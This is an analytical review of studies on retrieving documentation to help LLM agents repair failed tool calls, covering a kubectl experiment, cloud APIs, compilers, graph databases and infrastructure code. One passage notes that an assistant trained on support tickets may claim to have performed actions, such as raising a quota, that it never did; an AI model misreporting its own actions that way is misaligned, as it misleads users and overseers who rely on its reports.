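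Neither the paper nor the component's documentation gives the number of passages a search returns. For comparison, Red Hat's *Chapter 7. AutoRAG configuration parameters* lists 3, 5 and 10 chunks as the defaults for its own retrieval system. At 1,500 characters each, 3 to 10 chunks would be about 1,100 to 3,800 tokens. A search that returns too few chunks may leave out the right page, and one that returns too many may make that page hard for the agent to find.

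The documentation's configuration example sets the chunk size to 100 characters, one-fifteenth of the size used in the experiments. A chunk that short holds about one sentence, so a developer who copies the example may get passages that name a flag without explaining it.

According to the documentation, IBM has tested the component mostly on Kubernetes and not on very large documents. IBM recommends it mainly for smaller models and for well-documented tools that are rare in training data. The component can run without any documents, but then it adds nothing to plain reflection.

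A developer also has to connect the component to the agent. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed four programs that run models and two gateways that route requests to them. None of the six added anything to a failed tool result, so the harness has to add any retrieved text. Some harnesses support this. Claude Code, for example, lets developers attach a script that adds context after a failed call.

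### Where a repair can go wrong

RAG Repair relies on the harness or the agent to detect the failure. The toolkit has a separate component, Silent Error Review, for responses that look successful but contain text such as "Service under maintenance". It prompts a model to judge whether the response fulfilled the user's request fully, partly or not at all. In Wright and colleagues' test on database queries, adding this component nearly doubled an agent's average success rate, counting partial successes. They evaluated their components one at a time, so the result does not show how well Silent Error Review would work as a trigger for retrieval. Its verdict would also give the search less information than a specific error message would.

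A vague error message makes retrieval harder even when the harness detects the failure. If the tool returns only "Operation failed.", the search key contains little beyond the request and the call, so the search will probably return general pages about the command, which the model may not need. Tool authors can improve retrieval by writing specific error messages, which also help the model directly.

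The key can also repeat the model's own mistake. In the example above, the word `alerts` appears in the request, the failed command and the error, while the right page is about events. An embedding may still connect the two because their meanings are close, but BM25 cannot because it matches exact words. If a few StackExchange questions discuss alerts from a monitoring system, BM25 may rank them highly because the word is rare, even though they have nothing to do with the command.

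According to Chroma's *agentic search* guide, a single search can't refine its query when the results are inadequate. RAG-Repair can search again, but only after another call fails, so the process ends if a command runs without error but is useless, such as `kubectl api-versions`. An alternative is to have a model describe the user's goal without the rejected term and search with that description. This requires another model call.

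Even a passage on the right subject may describe a different version of the tool. Before Kubernetes 1.18, released in 2020, `kubectl run` could create a deployment, which keeps a set number of copies of an application running. Since that version, it has created only a single pod. A model that follows an old StackExchange answer may write a command that runs but doesn't do what the answer describes. RAG-Repair's StackExchange questions come from RedPajama, a dataset released in 2023, so they cannot cover anything newer.

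Splitting documents into chunks adds a similar risk. Gradient Flow gives the example of a passage that mentions "the company's revenue" without naming the company. A chunk from the middle of a kubectl page may list flags without naming the command they belong to, and the model may attach a valid flag to the wrong command. A developer can reduce this risk by adding the command and version to the start of every chunk.

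The repair model may also copy details from an example. When a user wanted to create a service called `catalog-service-clusterip`, DeepSeek-V3 produced `kubectl expose pod hello-node-64c578bdf8-jp7dt`. Tsay and colleagues describe this as hallucinating parameters. The name probably came from an example, since `hello-node` is standard in Kubernetes tutorials, and TransIP's *deploying hello node in kubernetes* shows a pod called `hello-node-74bfcb5b58-zkxdt`. That example could have been in the model's training data rather than in a retrieved passage. A harness could catch many such mistakes by checking that every object name in the new call appears in the user's request or in earlier cluster output.

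RAG-Repair rewrites one call, but the fault may lie elsewhere in the task. For example, if an agent tries to update a record that it should have created two steps earlier, rewriting the update will not help. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) instead treats repair as a search for a new sequence of calls. Its method first chooses which kinds of change to make, such as creating or updating a record, and then looks for calls that carry them out.

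### Supplying the documentation from the start

A developer could avoid the search by putting all the documentation in the prompt. Anthropic recommended this in 2024 for collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. At four characters per token, RAG-Repair's 287 documents would fit if they averaged less than about 2,800 characters, and the manual pages alone would fit if they averaged less than about 7,900. This may well be feasible for an agent that uses only kubectl. Tsay and colleagues object that full documentation takes up too much of the context window, but that objection applies more strongly to an agent with dozens of tools.

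A larger difference is the number of tokens the model processes. Suppose the documentation is 100,000 tokens long and a task takes 20 model calls, with three failed tool calls. If the model receives all the documentation from the start, it processes 2 million tokens of it. Retrieving five chunks after each failure adds about 5,600 tokens. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which narrows the gap in price, but the full documentation still takes up space in the context window on every call.

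Retrieval adds little delay to a repair, since the search takes milliseconds and reflection without retrieval also needs a model call to write the repair. But the failed call has already taken time, and an agent with the manual in its prompt might never have tried `kubectl list`. Providing documentation before the first call can also prevent mistakes that later retrieval cannot undo, such as a command that deletes the wrong objects, and mistakes that produce no error message and so never trigger a search.

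But a long prompt can distract the model. Wright and colleagues report that large tool responses draw the model's attention away from the user's task, and that accuracy falls as the responses get longer. Their JSON Processor has the model write a short program to extract the answer instead of reading the whole response. This improved results by an average of 16% across 15 models and about 1,300 queries. The test used structured data, so a manual may affect the model differently. A few retrieved chunks can also distract a model, and retrieval lowered the pass rate of five of the eleven models in the kubectl experiment.

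A developer can instead use past failures to improve the short tool descriptions that the agent always sees. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) does this in rounds. A model compares each failed run with the correct answer and decides whether the description caused the failure. It then plans changes to particular fields, such as the explanation of an argument, and rewrites the description from the original text so that errors don't build up across rounds. Later agents see the correction before their first call, without having to search for it. But the method requires failed runs with known correct answers, whereas RAG-Repair needs only a folder of documents to start.

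## The kubectl experiment on retrieved documentation

The kubectl experiment by Tsay and colleagues tests whether retrieved documents help a model repair a failed call, and its results are mixed. With documents, six of eleven models wrote more commands that ran, but the average pass rate fell slightly. In a small sample that the researchers checked by hand, the repaired commands did what the user asked more often, mainly because two small models improved.

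### Failed commands from ITBench

The failed commands came from an agent built for *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of IT operations. The benchmark plants faults in working Kubernetes clusters, such as a memory leak or a wrong software image, and has agents diagnose and fix them. The agent describes what it wants in ordinary language, for instance "list all of the pods in the default namespace", and a tool uses a language model to turn the description into a kubectl command, in this case `kubectl get pods -n default`.

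So many of the requests that Tsay and colleagues call user queries were probably written by an agent partway through an investigation, not by a person. Some of those requests may have made little sense to begin with. The agent diagnosed 13.8% of the faults with GPT-4o, the strongest model that Jha and colleagues tried in this role, and 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Tsay and colleagues kept only failed commands that involved the OpenTelemetry Demo, a sample online shop, because they could install the shop on a fresh test cluster and run the repairs there. They also dropped every failure whose error contained the phrase "not found". A correct command such as `kubectl get pod 042` returns that error if the test cluster has no pod 042, and no rewriting would make it run. The filter makes the pass rate more meaningful, but it also removes many errors that an agent could fix by looking up the right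 name. It probably removes the missing namespace error that the paper uses to introduce post-execution errors.

This left 772 commands. Llama 3.1 8B had written 355 of them, GPT-4o 208, and four other models the remaining 209. Eleven models then tried to repair the commands, but only four of them had written any. In a working agent, a model usually reflects on its own mistakes. Here Mistral Large, for example, corrected only other models' mistakes, which may be easier because it doesn't necessarily share the misconceptions behind them.

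Each model worked under two conditions: a baseline of plain self-reflection, and retrieval from the 101 manual pages and 186 StackExchange questions.

### Pass rates of the eleven models

| Model | Without documents | With documents | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 62.7% | +7.0 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 55.7% | 38.7% | −17.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19.6% | 34.4% | +14.8 |
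| Phi-4 | 32.9% | 34.9% | +2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.4% | 49.7% | +9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.4% | 32.4% | −20.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 46.1% | 45.4% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.2% | 55.2% | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.7% | 40.3% | +0.6 |
| Mistral Large | 44.1% | 14.4% | −29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 45.1% | −3.7 |
| Mean | 43.4% | 41.2% | −2.2 |

The paper's abstract reports that retrieval made commands more likely to run for 55% of the models (six of eleven). Of those six, four gained more than 5 points and two gained 2 points or less. Of the other five, three lost between 17 and 30 points. The mean depends heavily on Mistral Large, without which retrieval would have raised the average by half a point. The median change across all models was +0.6 points, so a developer who picked one at random had roughly even odds of a benefit.

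Tsay and colleagues report no significance tests. If the 772 commands were independent, chance could produce a difference of up to about 5 points between two pass rates. The small changes for Phi-4, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o are therefore uninformative, while the large gains and losses are probably real for this set of commands. The margin is wider if many commands fail in the same way, which seems likely because the researchers selected "unique" errors for their manual check.

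Model family fits the results better than model size. All three Llama models improved, by an average of 9.8 points, while the other eight models lost an average of 6.7. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 improved and Granite got worse, though both have about 8 billion parameters. Among the large models, Llama 3.3 70B improved and Mistral Large got worse. The experiment does not show why the Llama models gained, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

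Tsay and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's result to invented parameters, such as the tutorial pod name that the model put into a command for an unrelated service. They do not explain Mistral Large's result and left that model out of the manual check. Its pass rate of 14.4% is low enough to suggest a formatting problem in its replies, perhaps extra text that a shell cannot run, but this is a guess.

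### Correctness on 25 errors

To check whether the repaired commands did what the user asked, the researchers examined the repairs that seven of the models made for 25 unique errors, with and without documents. They sorted the resulting 350 commands into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the request | Finds a named deployment in any namespace by listing all deployments and filtering the output |
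| Partially correct | Answers only part of it | Drains a node by force, as asked, but ignores the condition about which pods to target |
| Adjacent | Does not answer it but is a reasonable first step | Lists all deployments in all namespaces without filtering for the name |
| Incorrect | Runs but is no help | `kubectl api-versions` for a request about alerts |
| Error | Fails to run | Any command with a non-zero exit code, even if it is almost right |

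Two of the authors sorted the same 25 cases independently. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, which is good for a judgement of this kind. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalizes disagreements between neighbouring categories less than those between distant ones. However, the paper does not mention hiding from the annotators which repairs had used documents, and researchers who know this may favour their own method in close cases.

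The paper reports proportions, but the table below gives the number of cases, which is easier to interpret because each case is worth 4 percentage points. In each cell, the first number is the result without documents and the second is the result with them.

| Model | Correct, out of 25 | Ran but incorrect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 → 7 | 13 → 7 | 7 → 9 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 3 → 6 | 9 → 5 | 11 → 12 |
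| Llama 4 Maverick | 11 → 13 | 4 → 7 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 → 11 | 0 → 3 | 11 → 10 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 → 8 | 7 → 5 | 8 → 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 4 | 3 → 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 → 8 | 4 → 5 | 9 → 8 |
| Total, out of 175 | 50 → 63 | 47 → 36 | 55 → 60 |

With retrieved documents, average correctness rose from 29% to 36%, a gain of 7 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. The abstract gives the improvement as 36%, which matches the average correctness with documents rather than the increase.

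Llama 3.1 8B accounts for 6 of the 13 extra correct repairs, and Granite, the other small model, accounts for 3. The five larger models together gained 4 out of 125. Tsay and colleagues suggest that small models may have seen too little about kubectl in training. The pattern fits that explanation, but models that start near zero also have more room to improve.

Only Llama's gain is hard to explain by chance. If the documents made no difference, a change at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, assuming Llama still repaired the one case it had repaired before. If it lost that case and gained seven others, the probability would be 7%. For Granite's gain of three, the probability is at least 25%. These probabilities are not corrected for picking the largest gain among seven models.

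The benefit is still smaller if partial and adjacent repairs count as successes, since an agent can take more than one command to finish a request. By this measure, helpful repairs rose from 73 to 79 out of 175 with documents, or 3.4 percentage points. All of the gain came from the two small models, which rose from 10 to 17, while the five larger models went from 63 to 62. For the larger models, documents mostly turned partial answers and reasonable first steps into either complete answers or failures.

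The 25 errors were also easier than the full set. Without documents, the seven models wrote commands that ran in 69% of these cases, compared with 49% across all 772. One likely reason is that the sample contains each kind of error only once, while the full set repeats the common ones. The correctness figures may therefore not hold for the errors the agent made most often.

### When pass rate and correctness disagree

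The two measures need to be read together, as Granite's results show. On the full set, documents cut its pass rate from 55.7% to 38.7%, one of the worst results in the experiment, but in the sample they raised its correct repairs from 3 to 6. Without documents, 14 of Granite's commands in the sample ran, and 9 of those were no help at all. With documents, 13 ran and 5 were no help. Retrieval seems to have led the model to attempt more specific commands, which fail more often than simple ones but are more likely to do what the user wanted.

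The baseline results also show that a model can get the highest pass rate by writing safe but irrelevant commands. Without documents, the two 8-billion-parameter models had the highest pass rates of all eleven, ahead of GPT-4o and several much larger open models. In the sample, 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's commands ran but only 1 was correct, while 14 of GPT-4o's ran and 9 of those were correct.

Only Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick improved on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate rose by 13 points, but it produced one fewer correct repair. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Granite produced more correct repairs despite lower pass rates. Some of this disagreement between the two measures is noise in a sample of 25, but there is enough of it that the pass rate alone cannot establish whether retrieval helps.

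With retrieved documents, DeepSeek-V3's correct repairs stayed at 10, its incorrect ones fell from 10 to 4, and its errors rose from 3 to 8. This is a clear loss by pass rate, but it may be an improvement for an agent, because an error prompts another repair, while a command that runs and returns something irrelevant ends the repair and may mislead the agent. In contrast, GPT-4o's count of commands that ran but didn't help rose from zero to three with documents.

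### Manual pages compared with troubleshooting posts

Tsay and colleagues also tested the two kinds of document separately, on five models.

| Model | No documents | Manual pages only | Posts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 34% | 58% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 46% | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 37% | 47% | 45% |
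| Mean | 46.6% | 43.2% | 53.0% | 51.6% |

Manual pages alone lowered the pass rate of three models, including GPT-4o, whose rate fell by 12 points. Posts alone led to higher pass rates than manual pages alone on every model, by an average of 9.8 points, although Llama 3.3 70B accounts for half of that average. Adding the manual to the posts changed little, and GPT-4o did best with no documents.

The choice of models favors retrieval. The researchers took the five with the highest pass rates, and their list matches the ranking with documents rather than the baseline ranking without them. It leaves out Granite, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, whose pass rates fell the most when documents were added. Documents raised the mean pass rate of the chosen five by 5 points. They lowered the mean for the top five in the baseline by 7 points, though choosing models that way would be unfair to retrieval.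 The comparison between posts and manual pages is less affected by this selection because both conditions use retrieval.

The experiment did not test why posts might work better. One possible explanation is that people who ask for help tend to paste in their error message, so a search for that message should find the right post more easily than the right manual page. Manuals describe what a command accepts but seldom list its error messages. Kubectl's manual pages also repeat many of the same options across commands, so a 1,500-character passage may contain little that is specific to the command in question.

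Posts may also raise the pass rate more than they raise correctness. StackExchange answers often include a complete command that worked for somebody, and a model that copies its structure will probably produce something that runs, whether or not it fits the request. Tsay and colleagues checked correctness only with both kinds of document together, so the advantage of posts might shrink or disappear if correctness were measured for each kind separately. The paper's best example of a correct repair, the replacement of `kubectl get alerts`, came from a manual page.

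Selection may also matter, because the posts had passed a vote while the manual was unfiltered. The models had probably seen the official documentation during training, in which case the manual pages would have added little new information.

Work on other tasks partly supports the conjectures. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), agents kept notes while working through several hundred tasks on business software. Most of the notes covered pitfalls and field names, such as which on-screen label corresponds to which API field, rather than the basic procedure, so they were closer to a troubleshooting post than to a manual. The notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, a less common platform, but by only 1.6 points on GitLab, whose API was already familiar to the model. Kubernetes is probably similar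 to GitLab in this respect.

Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, compared documentation with old support tickets as sources for a university's computing help desk. They argue that documentation describes a system as its designers intended it and does not cover the user's specific error, while old tickets record what fixed it. Their measurements support this only weakly. On a scale from 1 to 5, two language models rated the correctness of answers at 2.78 with retrieved documentation, 2.86 with retrieved tickets, and 2.87 for a small model without any retrieval. The reference answers also came from tickets, which should have favoured retrieval from tickets.

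Many tickets record something a staff member did, such as raising a storage quota, and an assistant that learns from such a ticket may claim to have done the same. Barezi and colleagues had to rewrite these answers as instructions before using them. Posts may have the same drawback.

In contrast, the earlier *DocPrompting* (2022) found that retrieved documentation helped models much more than retrieved examples did when they wrote shell commands and other code from descriptions. But its pool of examples apparently lacked the commands in the test, whereas Tsay and colleagues chose posts about the tool that had failed. The models in *DocPrompting* were also writing a first command, so there was no error message to match against a post.

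### Alternative search settings

The researchers varied the search for four of the models, and some of the changes affected the results as much as adding documents had. Smaller passages made no consistent difference. With 500-character passages, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63% to 67%, while the other three models fell by 1 to 4 points.

The choice of embedding model had a larger effect. With Jina v2, the pass rate fell by 6 to 17 points on all four models, even though Jina v2 is trained partly on code. Mixtral 8x22B reached only 28%, compared with 46% without documents. With an IBM Granite embedding model, Llama 3.1 8B reached 68%, the best result in the study, but Llama 4 Maverick and Mixtral 8x22B each lost 6 points. The paper prints an impossible "6.3" for Llama 3.3 70B with the Granite model.

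These results show that the content of the retrieved passages matters, because the collection and passage size stayed the same while the chosen passages changed. The main table describes only one retrieval configuration, and a developer who builds a similar system with a different embedding model could get a clear gain or a clear loss from the same documents.

### Missing controls

Besides giving the model information, adding documents lengthens the prompt, adds instructions to consult them, and reduces the share of the prompt taken up by the request and the error. To separate these effects, the experiment would need a condition with irrelevant text of the same length. For example, if irrelevant text lowered pass rates by 10 points and manual pages lowered them by only 3, the manual pages would be supplying useful information. Gupta used this kind of control for recovery advice, giving some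 agents a neutral reminder instead.

The paper does not report how often the search found a relevant passage, so a model that failed with manual pages may have received the wrong page or misused the right one. A condition with the right page supplied by hand would show how much of the disappointing result for manuals comes from the search and how much from the pages themselves.

Both conditions ask for one rewritten command, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference between them, although they might in several of the experiments on hints.

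A smaller worry is that an earlier repair could have affected whether a later one ran, because some of the commands change the state of the cluster. For example, draining a node evicts the applications running there. The researchers started from a fresh installation, but the paper does not describe restoring it between repairs.

The experiment covers only kubectl, which is a popular tool, so it cannot test the Agent Lifecycle Toolkit documentation's plausible advice to use retrieval for tools that are rare in training data. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current frontier models probably gain little from documents on a tool as common as kubectl, since the larger models in the sample gained so little, but this is an extrapolation from 25 errors.

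### Follow-up work in 2026

There appears to be no published replication of the kubectl study. The toolkit paper by Wright and colleagues, which shares several authors with the study, lists RAG Repair among its ten components but gives new results only for three others. It states that all the components "show clear gains over baseline settings". For RAG Repair, this is a fair description of correctness in the two small models, but not of the pass rates. The toolkit's documentation page gives only the results of the manual check and refers readers to the original paper for the rest.

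In the nearest later test on Kubernetes, reported in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) gave an agent retrieved reports on past incidents before its first tool call, rather than documentation after a failed one. They planted faults in a cluster and scored the agent from 0 to 1 on whether it detected the fault, diagnosed it, fixed it and avoided causing new problems. In the control condition, the search ran but a filter discarded all its results. They specified in advance which results would count as success.

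Across three kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each per condition, the average score was 0.801 with retrieval and 0.762 without it. This difference was not statistically significant. Retrieval clearly helped with one fault, a missing key in a Kubernetes Secret (an object that stores passwords and similar data), and a second test of 360 runs confirmed this. It did not reliably help with the other faults.

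Their experience with small samples is a reason for caution about the kubectl study's results, which come from 25 errors. For a fault in which an application had too little processor time, three runs per condition suggested that retrieval added 17 points out of 100. The estimate fell to 9 with 20 runs and to −3 with 40. An earlier analysis of the agent's ordinary work attributed a 19% improvement to retrieval, but it compared incidents where the search found a good match with incidents where it found none. The incidents with a good match were easier anyway, because the agent had usually solved something similar before.

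Odmark and colleagues conclude that the number of stored reports matters less than whether the closest matches have the same cause as the current fault. For the processor fault, the search mostly returned reports about applications that had run out of memory, a problem with a similar description but a different remedy.

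## Retrieved documentation for APIs, compilers and databases

The mixed results of the kubectl experiment may be typical of retrieval, or they may come from testing one popular tool with an unreliable search. Studies of other tools help distinguish these explanations, although some supply documents before the first call, some after the model has drafted a call but before anything runs, and some only after an error. Documents helped most when the model knew little about the tool or when the text addressed the specific error. But on APIs that GPT-4o already knew well, it did 39 percentage points worse with a search that often returned the wrong page.

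### Rare and common cloud APIs

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python programs that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each program breaks off just before an API call, which the model has to write. The paper classes an API as rare if it appears at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code for training models, and as common if it appears more than 100 times.

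A call counted as valid if it named the right API and its arguments fitted that API's list of required and optional arguments. Nothing was run, so the score doesn't show whether the argument values were sensible. The invalid calls were of three kinds:

- The model invented an API that doesn't exist.
- It chose the right API but used it incorrectly, for example by leaving out a required argument.
- It called a real API that was the wrong one for the task.

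In a running program, the first two kinds would normally raise an error, but the third might not.

The system has the model draft a call, uses BM25 to find APIs with similar names, and has the model rewrite the call with their documentation in its prompt. To study the effect of bad searches, Jain and colleagues set the search in their main comparison to return the right page only half the time.

| GPT-4o, valid calls | No documents | Documents every time | Documents only when needed |
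|---|---|---|---|
| Rare APIs | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| In between | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Common APIs | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| All | 66.4% | 51.5% | 74.6% |

When GPT-4o was always given documents, it scored close to 50% on all three groups, which is about how often the search returned the right page. It seems to have called whichever API it was shown, even when it would have written the right call without help. Documents helped StarCoder2-3B, a smaller model, on rare APIs even when the search was poor, but on common APIs they made its results worse unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

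Results also depended on which part of the documentation the model received. When the search always returned the right page, a description of the API raised StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls from 41.8% to 53.2%, while a list of its arguments raised it to 86.8%. The full documentation raised it to 88.8% but took 685 tokens on average, compared with 53 for the argument list.

### Retrieving only when needed

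The last column of the table combines two rules for deciding when to search. The first, index lookup, searches if the drafted call names an API that isn't in the index of real ones. The second searches if the model's confidence, defined as the lowest probability among the tokens of the API's name, is below 0.8. The combined system searches if either condition is met. With GPT-4o, it searched for 51% of the rare APIs and 3% of the common ones.

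Index lookup is the closest of these methods to retrieval after a failure, because a call to a nonexistent API would fail when run. Compared with searching every time, it raised StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls on common APIs from 67.3% to 85.4%, but lowered it on rare APIs from 46.1% to 36.0%. The overall averages were almost equal, at 55.0% and 54.5%. Retrieving only after a failure thus protects calls that the model already gets right, but misses wrong calls that produce no error. The confidence rule can catch some of these, but only if the harness has access to the model's token probabilities.

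These are 2024 results, and newer models have probably learned many of the APIs that were rare then. The rules partly adapt to this, since a model that knows more should trigger fewer searches.

### Looking up an API's error codes

*AutoFeedback* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used documentation both before and after execution. Before execution, a program compares the drafted request with the API's documentation and reports any wrong API name, parameter name or data type to the model, up to three times. After execution, if the response doesn't meet the user's need, the system searches the documentation for an explanation of the error and gives it to the model along with the response, up to twice.

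The second loop helps with errors like one from a route planner, where the model had reversed latitude and longitude and the service returned only the code 20000. The documentation explained that longitude comes first.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tasks solved | One API call (116 tasks) | One or more calls (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Checks before execution | 87.1% | 85.1% |
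| Feedback after execution, no retrieval | 84.5% | 82.1% |
| Feedback after execution, with retrieval | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Both loops | 97.4% | 94.0% |

The third and fourth rows compare reflection with retrieval under the same limit on attempts, which few studies do. Reflection alone solved 16 more tasks than no feedback in the first set and 11 more in the second. Retrieval added 7 in each set, which is a useful gain but a small number of tasks. The model also received the API documentation with the original request, so the search may have helped partly by pointing the model to the relevant line.

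The loop depended on a judgement that the user's need had not been met, which an agent often can't make reliably. Even with that judgement, GPT-4 Turbo failed on a task about the yen's average exchange rate in July, repeatedly requesting the current rate instead. Every request succeeded, so there was no error to look up.

### Expert guidance for compiler errors

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. *RTLFixer* (2023) reports that about 55% of the errors in Verilog written by language models are syntax errors, which the compiler rejects. When compilation fails, the RTLFixer system retrieves guidance that human experts wrote for such errors, and the model repairs the code in a ReAct loop.

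Adding retrieval to this loop raised the share of errors fixed from 79.9% to 98.5% with GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 99% with GPT-4. The gain is probably large partly because this guidance, unlike a manual, gives the model instructions for handling a given error, but someone has to write those instructions first. Like a pass rate, the score doesn't establish that the code is correct, because code that compiles can still describe the wrong circuit. RTLFixer was worse at fixing faults that appear only in simulation.

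On other faulty hardware code, RTLFixer fell far short of its near-perfect score. *HDLdebugger* (2024), which presents a competing method, reports a pilot test in which RTLFixer repaired 28.4% of the programs. Retrieval may still have helped, since GPT-4 alone repaired 6.4%.

Both results are now out of date. VerilogEval, a standard test of writing Verilog, is nearly solved. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports an average of 97.2% on its human-written problems, compared with about 63% for a single attempt by GPT-4. In its best run, the system solved 133 of the 156 problems on the first iteration, so repair could add little. Some newer systems also retrieve material before the first draft. *CorrectRTL* (2026) gives the model verified circuit designs at that stage to reduce the number of errors that need correcting.

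### Relevant and random examples

*VeriRAG* (Qi, Du and colleagues, 2025) included a control that the kubectl experiment lacked. The model had to repair 317 circuit designs that compile but are hard to test after manufacture, for instance because a tester can't control an internal clock from outside the chip. It used a library of 35 other such designs, each with a correction made by hand.

The model received either the most similar design in the library and its correction, or a random design and its correction. In both conditions, it had five attempts and the same reports from the checking software. The similar design led to more successful repairs, so the benefit did not come only from seeing a worked example or having more text in the prompt.

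The paper's headline result, a rise from 7.0% to 53.8% with OpenAI's o1, overstates the effect of retrieval. The lower figure comes from a single attempt without any description of the errors, while the higher one also includes background information and up to five attempts. A repair counted only if it removed the fault and left the circuit's logic unchanged, a much stricter standard than compiling.

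Qi and colleagues converted each circuit design into a map of its components and connections, then trained a small network to place designs with the same kind of fault close together. They searched by this closeness rather than by the wording of the code, because similar circuits can have entirely different variable names. This fits the finding from the Kubernetes incident reports that a match helps when it shares the cause of the current fault.

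### Asking the database

A database can supply facts about itself that no manual contains. Chen and Ozsoy (2026), in *CypherGuard*, use these facts to correct queries in Cypher, the graph query language, at three points:

1. Before the first draft, the model receives the schema, a set of rules derived from earlier failures, and similar questions with their correct queries.
2. After the draft, a program corrects link types and directions that contradict the schema. It needs no model call for this.
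3. If the query raises an error or returns nothing, a repair loop runs for up to three rounds. For an empty result, the program first tries reversing the direction of the links. If that fails, it looks up the values in the query, and the model writes a new one.

For example, a query for films from the "United States" returned nothing. The lookup found that the database stores the country as "United States of America", and the program passed this spelling to the model.

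On 2,348 questions about seven databases, CypherGuard raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini from 63.4% to 88.5% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71.8% to 94.7%. A query counted as correct only if its results matched the reference answer. The gains on a second benchmark were smaller, 9.0 and 5.9 points. Chen and Ozsoy then tested GPT-5.4 mini with one part of CypherGuard removed at a time.

| Part removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
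|---|---|
| Whole repair loop | 10.8 |
| Similar questions with correct queries | 6.6 |
| Rules from earlier failures | 4.4 |
| Lookup of stored values | 2.3 |
| Generic query patterns | 1.2 |

The repair loop contributed most, but removing it also removes the extra attempts. Removing only the lookup of stored values is a cleaner test of retrieval after a failure, because the rest of the loop stays in place. The lookup accounts for about 55 more correct answers, and its effect ranged from nothing on the politics database to 4.9 points on the fictional characters database. LAST-CQ's hints, which explained a schema the model could already see, added about one point, so these results are consistent with the idea that retrieved text helps when it contains something new. No ablation removes the schema corrections in the second step, so their contribution is unknown.

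CypherGuard also corrects one kind of silent error. The politics database stores each diplomatic relation twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts every partner country twice. CypherGuard measures how often a link has a matching reverse link (95.2% for this relation) and rewrites the query to follow one direction. Most of the 270 answers that remained wrong came from queries that ran and returned plausible but incorrect rows, which the repair loop never examines.

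### Python libraries, infrastructure code and simulators

Models can still make many errors when retrieval is perfect. *Learning from Execution* (2026) tested models on Python libraries they were unlikely to know and put all the documentation each task needed in the prompt before the first attempt. Every model still solved fewer than 60% of the tasks on one try. One program called `len()` on an array type that doesn't support it and used a function, `ndx.average`, that wasn't in the supplied documentation. The documentation showed which functions existed, but the model did not reliably learn from it how to use them.

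Correct documentation can also describe the wrong version. In a case from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), a task required an old release of the plotting library seaborn. A model retrieved the official documentation and used `histplot`, which that release lacks, so the program failed. When given source code from the installed library, the model used the older `distplot` and succeeded.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tested both reflection and retrieval on 328 tasks that depend on a library's version. Reflection gave the model an error trace and a second attempt after a failure, while retrieval supplied documents for a first attempt, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of the documents.

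Infrastructure code describes the servers, networks and permissions that a cloud provider should set up. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) found that models can repair many errors in this code from feedback alone, including most of those caught while checking the code or planning the changes. But fixing violations of an organization's own policies usually required information missing from the request. In the same study, examples that software selected from earlier runs worked as well as examples retrieved for each task.

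Some of the information an agent needs is not in any documentation. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), the most common error, at 14.7%, was a parameter without a value, often the user's access key or network. The agent has to get such values from the user or the account, even if the documentation lists them as required. More rounds of feedback also have limited benefit. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), repairs of infrastructure code stopped improving after about five rounds, in line with earlier work on generating such code.

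Agents that run scientific simulators often combine retrieval with repair, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. Their developers agree that documentation can correct invented parameter names. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent that writes input files for the physics simulator MOOSE without retrieval. The agent handles established parts of the simulator reliably but may invent plausible parameter names for recent additions. According to *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), documentation can't confirm that the settings are consistent with each other or that they describe the simulation the user requested.

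### Documentation rewritten after trying the tool

Retrieving documentation more accurately won't help if the documentation is wrong. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model try each tool in advance and rewrite its documentation based on the results. The model calls the tool with different arguments until some calls work. For each working call, it writes a question that the call would answer, which produces an example without human labelling. It then revises the documentation repeatedly and keeps the versions that help an agent answer those questions.

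In one case, the documentation listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required parameters. They were actually named `from` and `to`, and were optional. After several failed calls, the model had corrected both mistakes.

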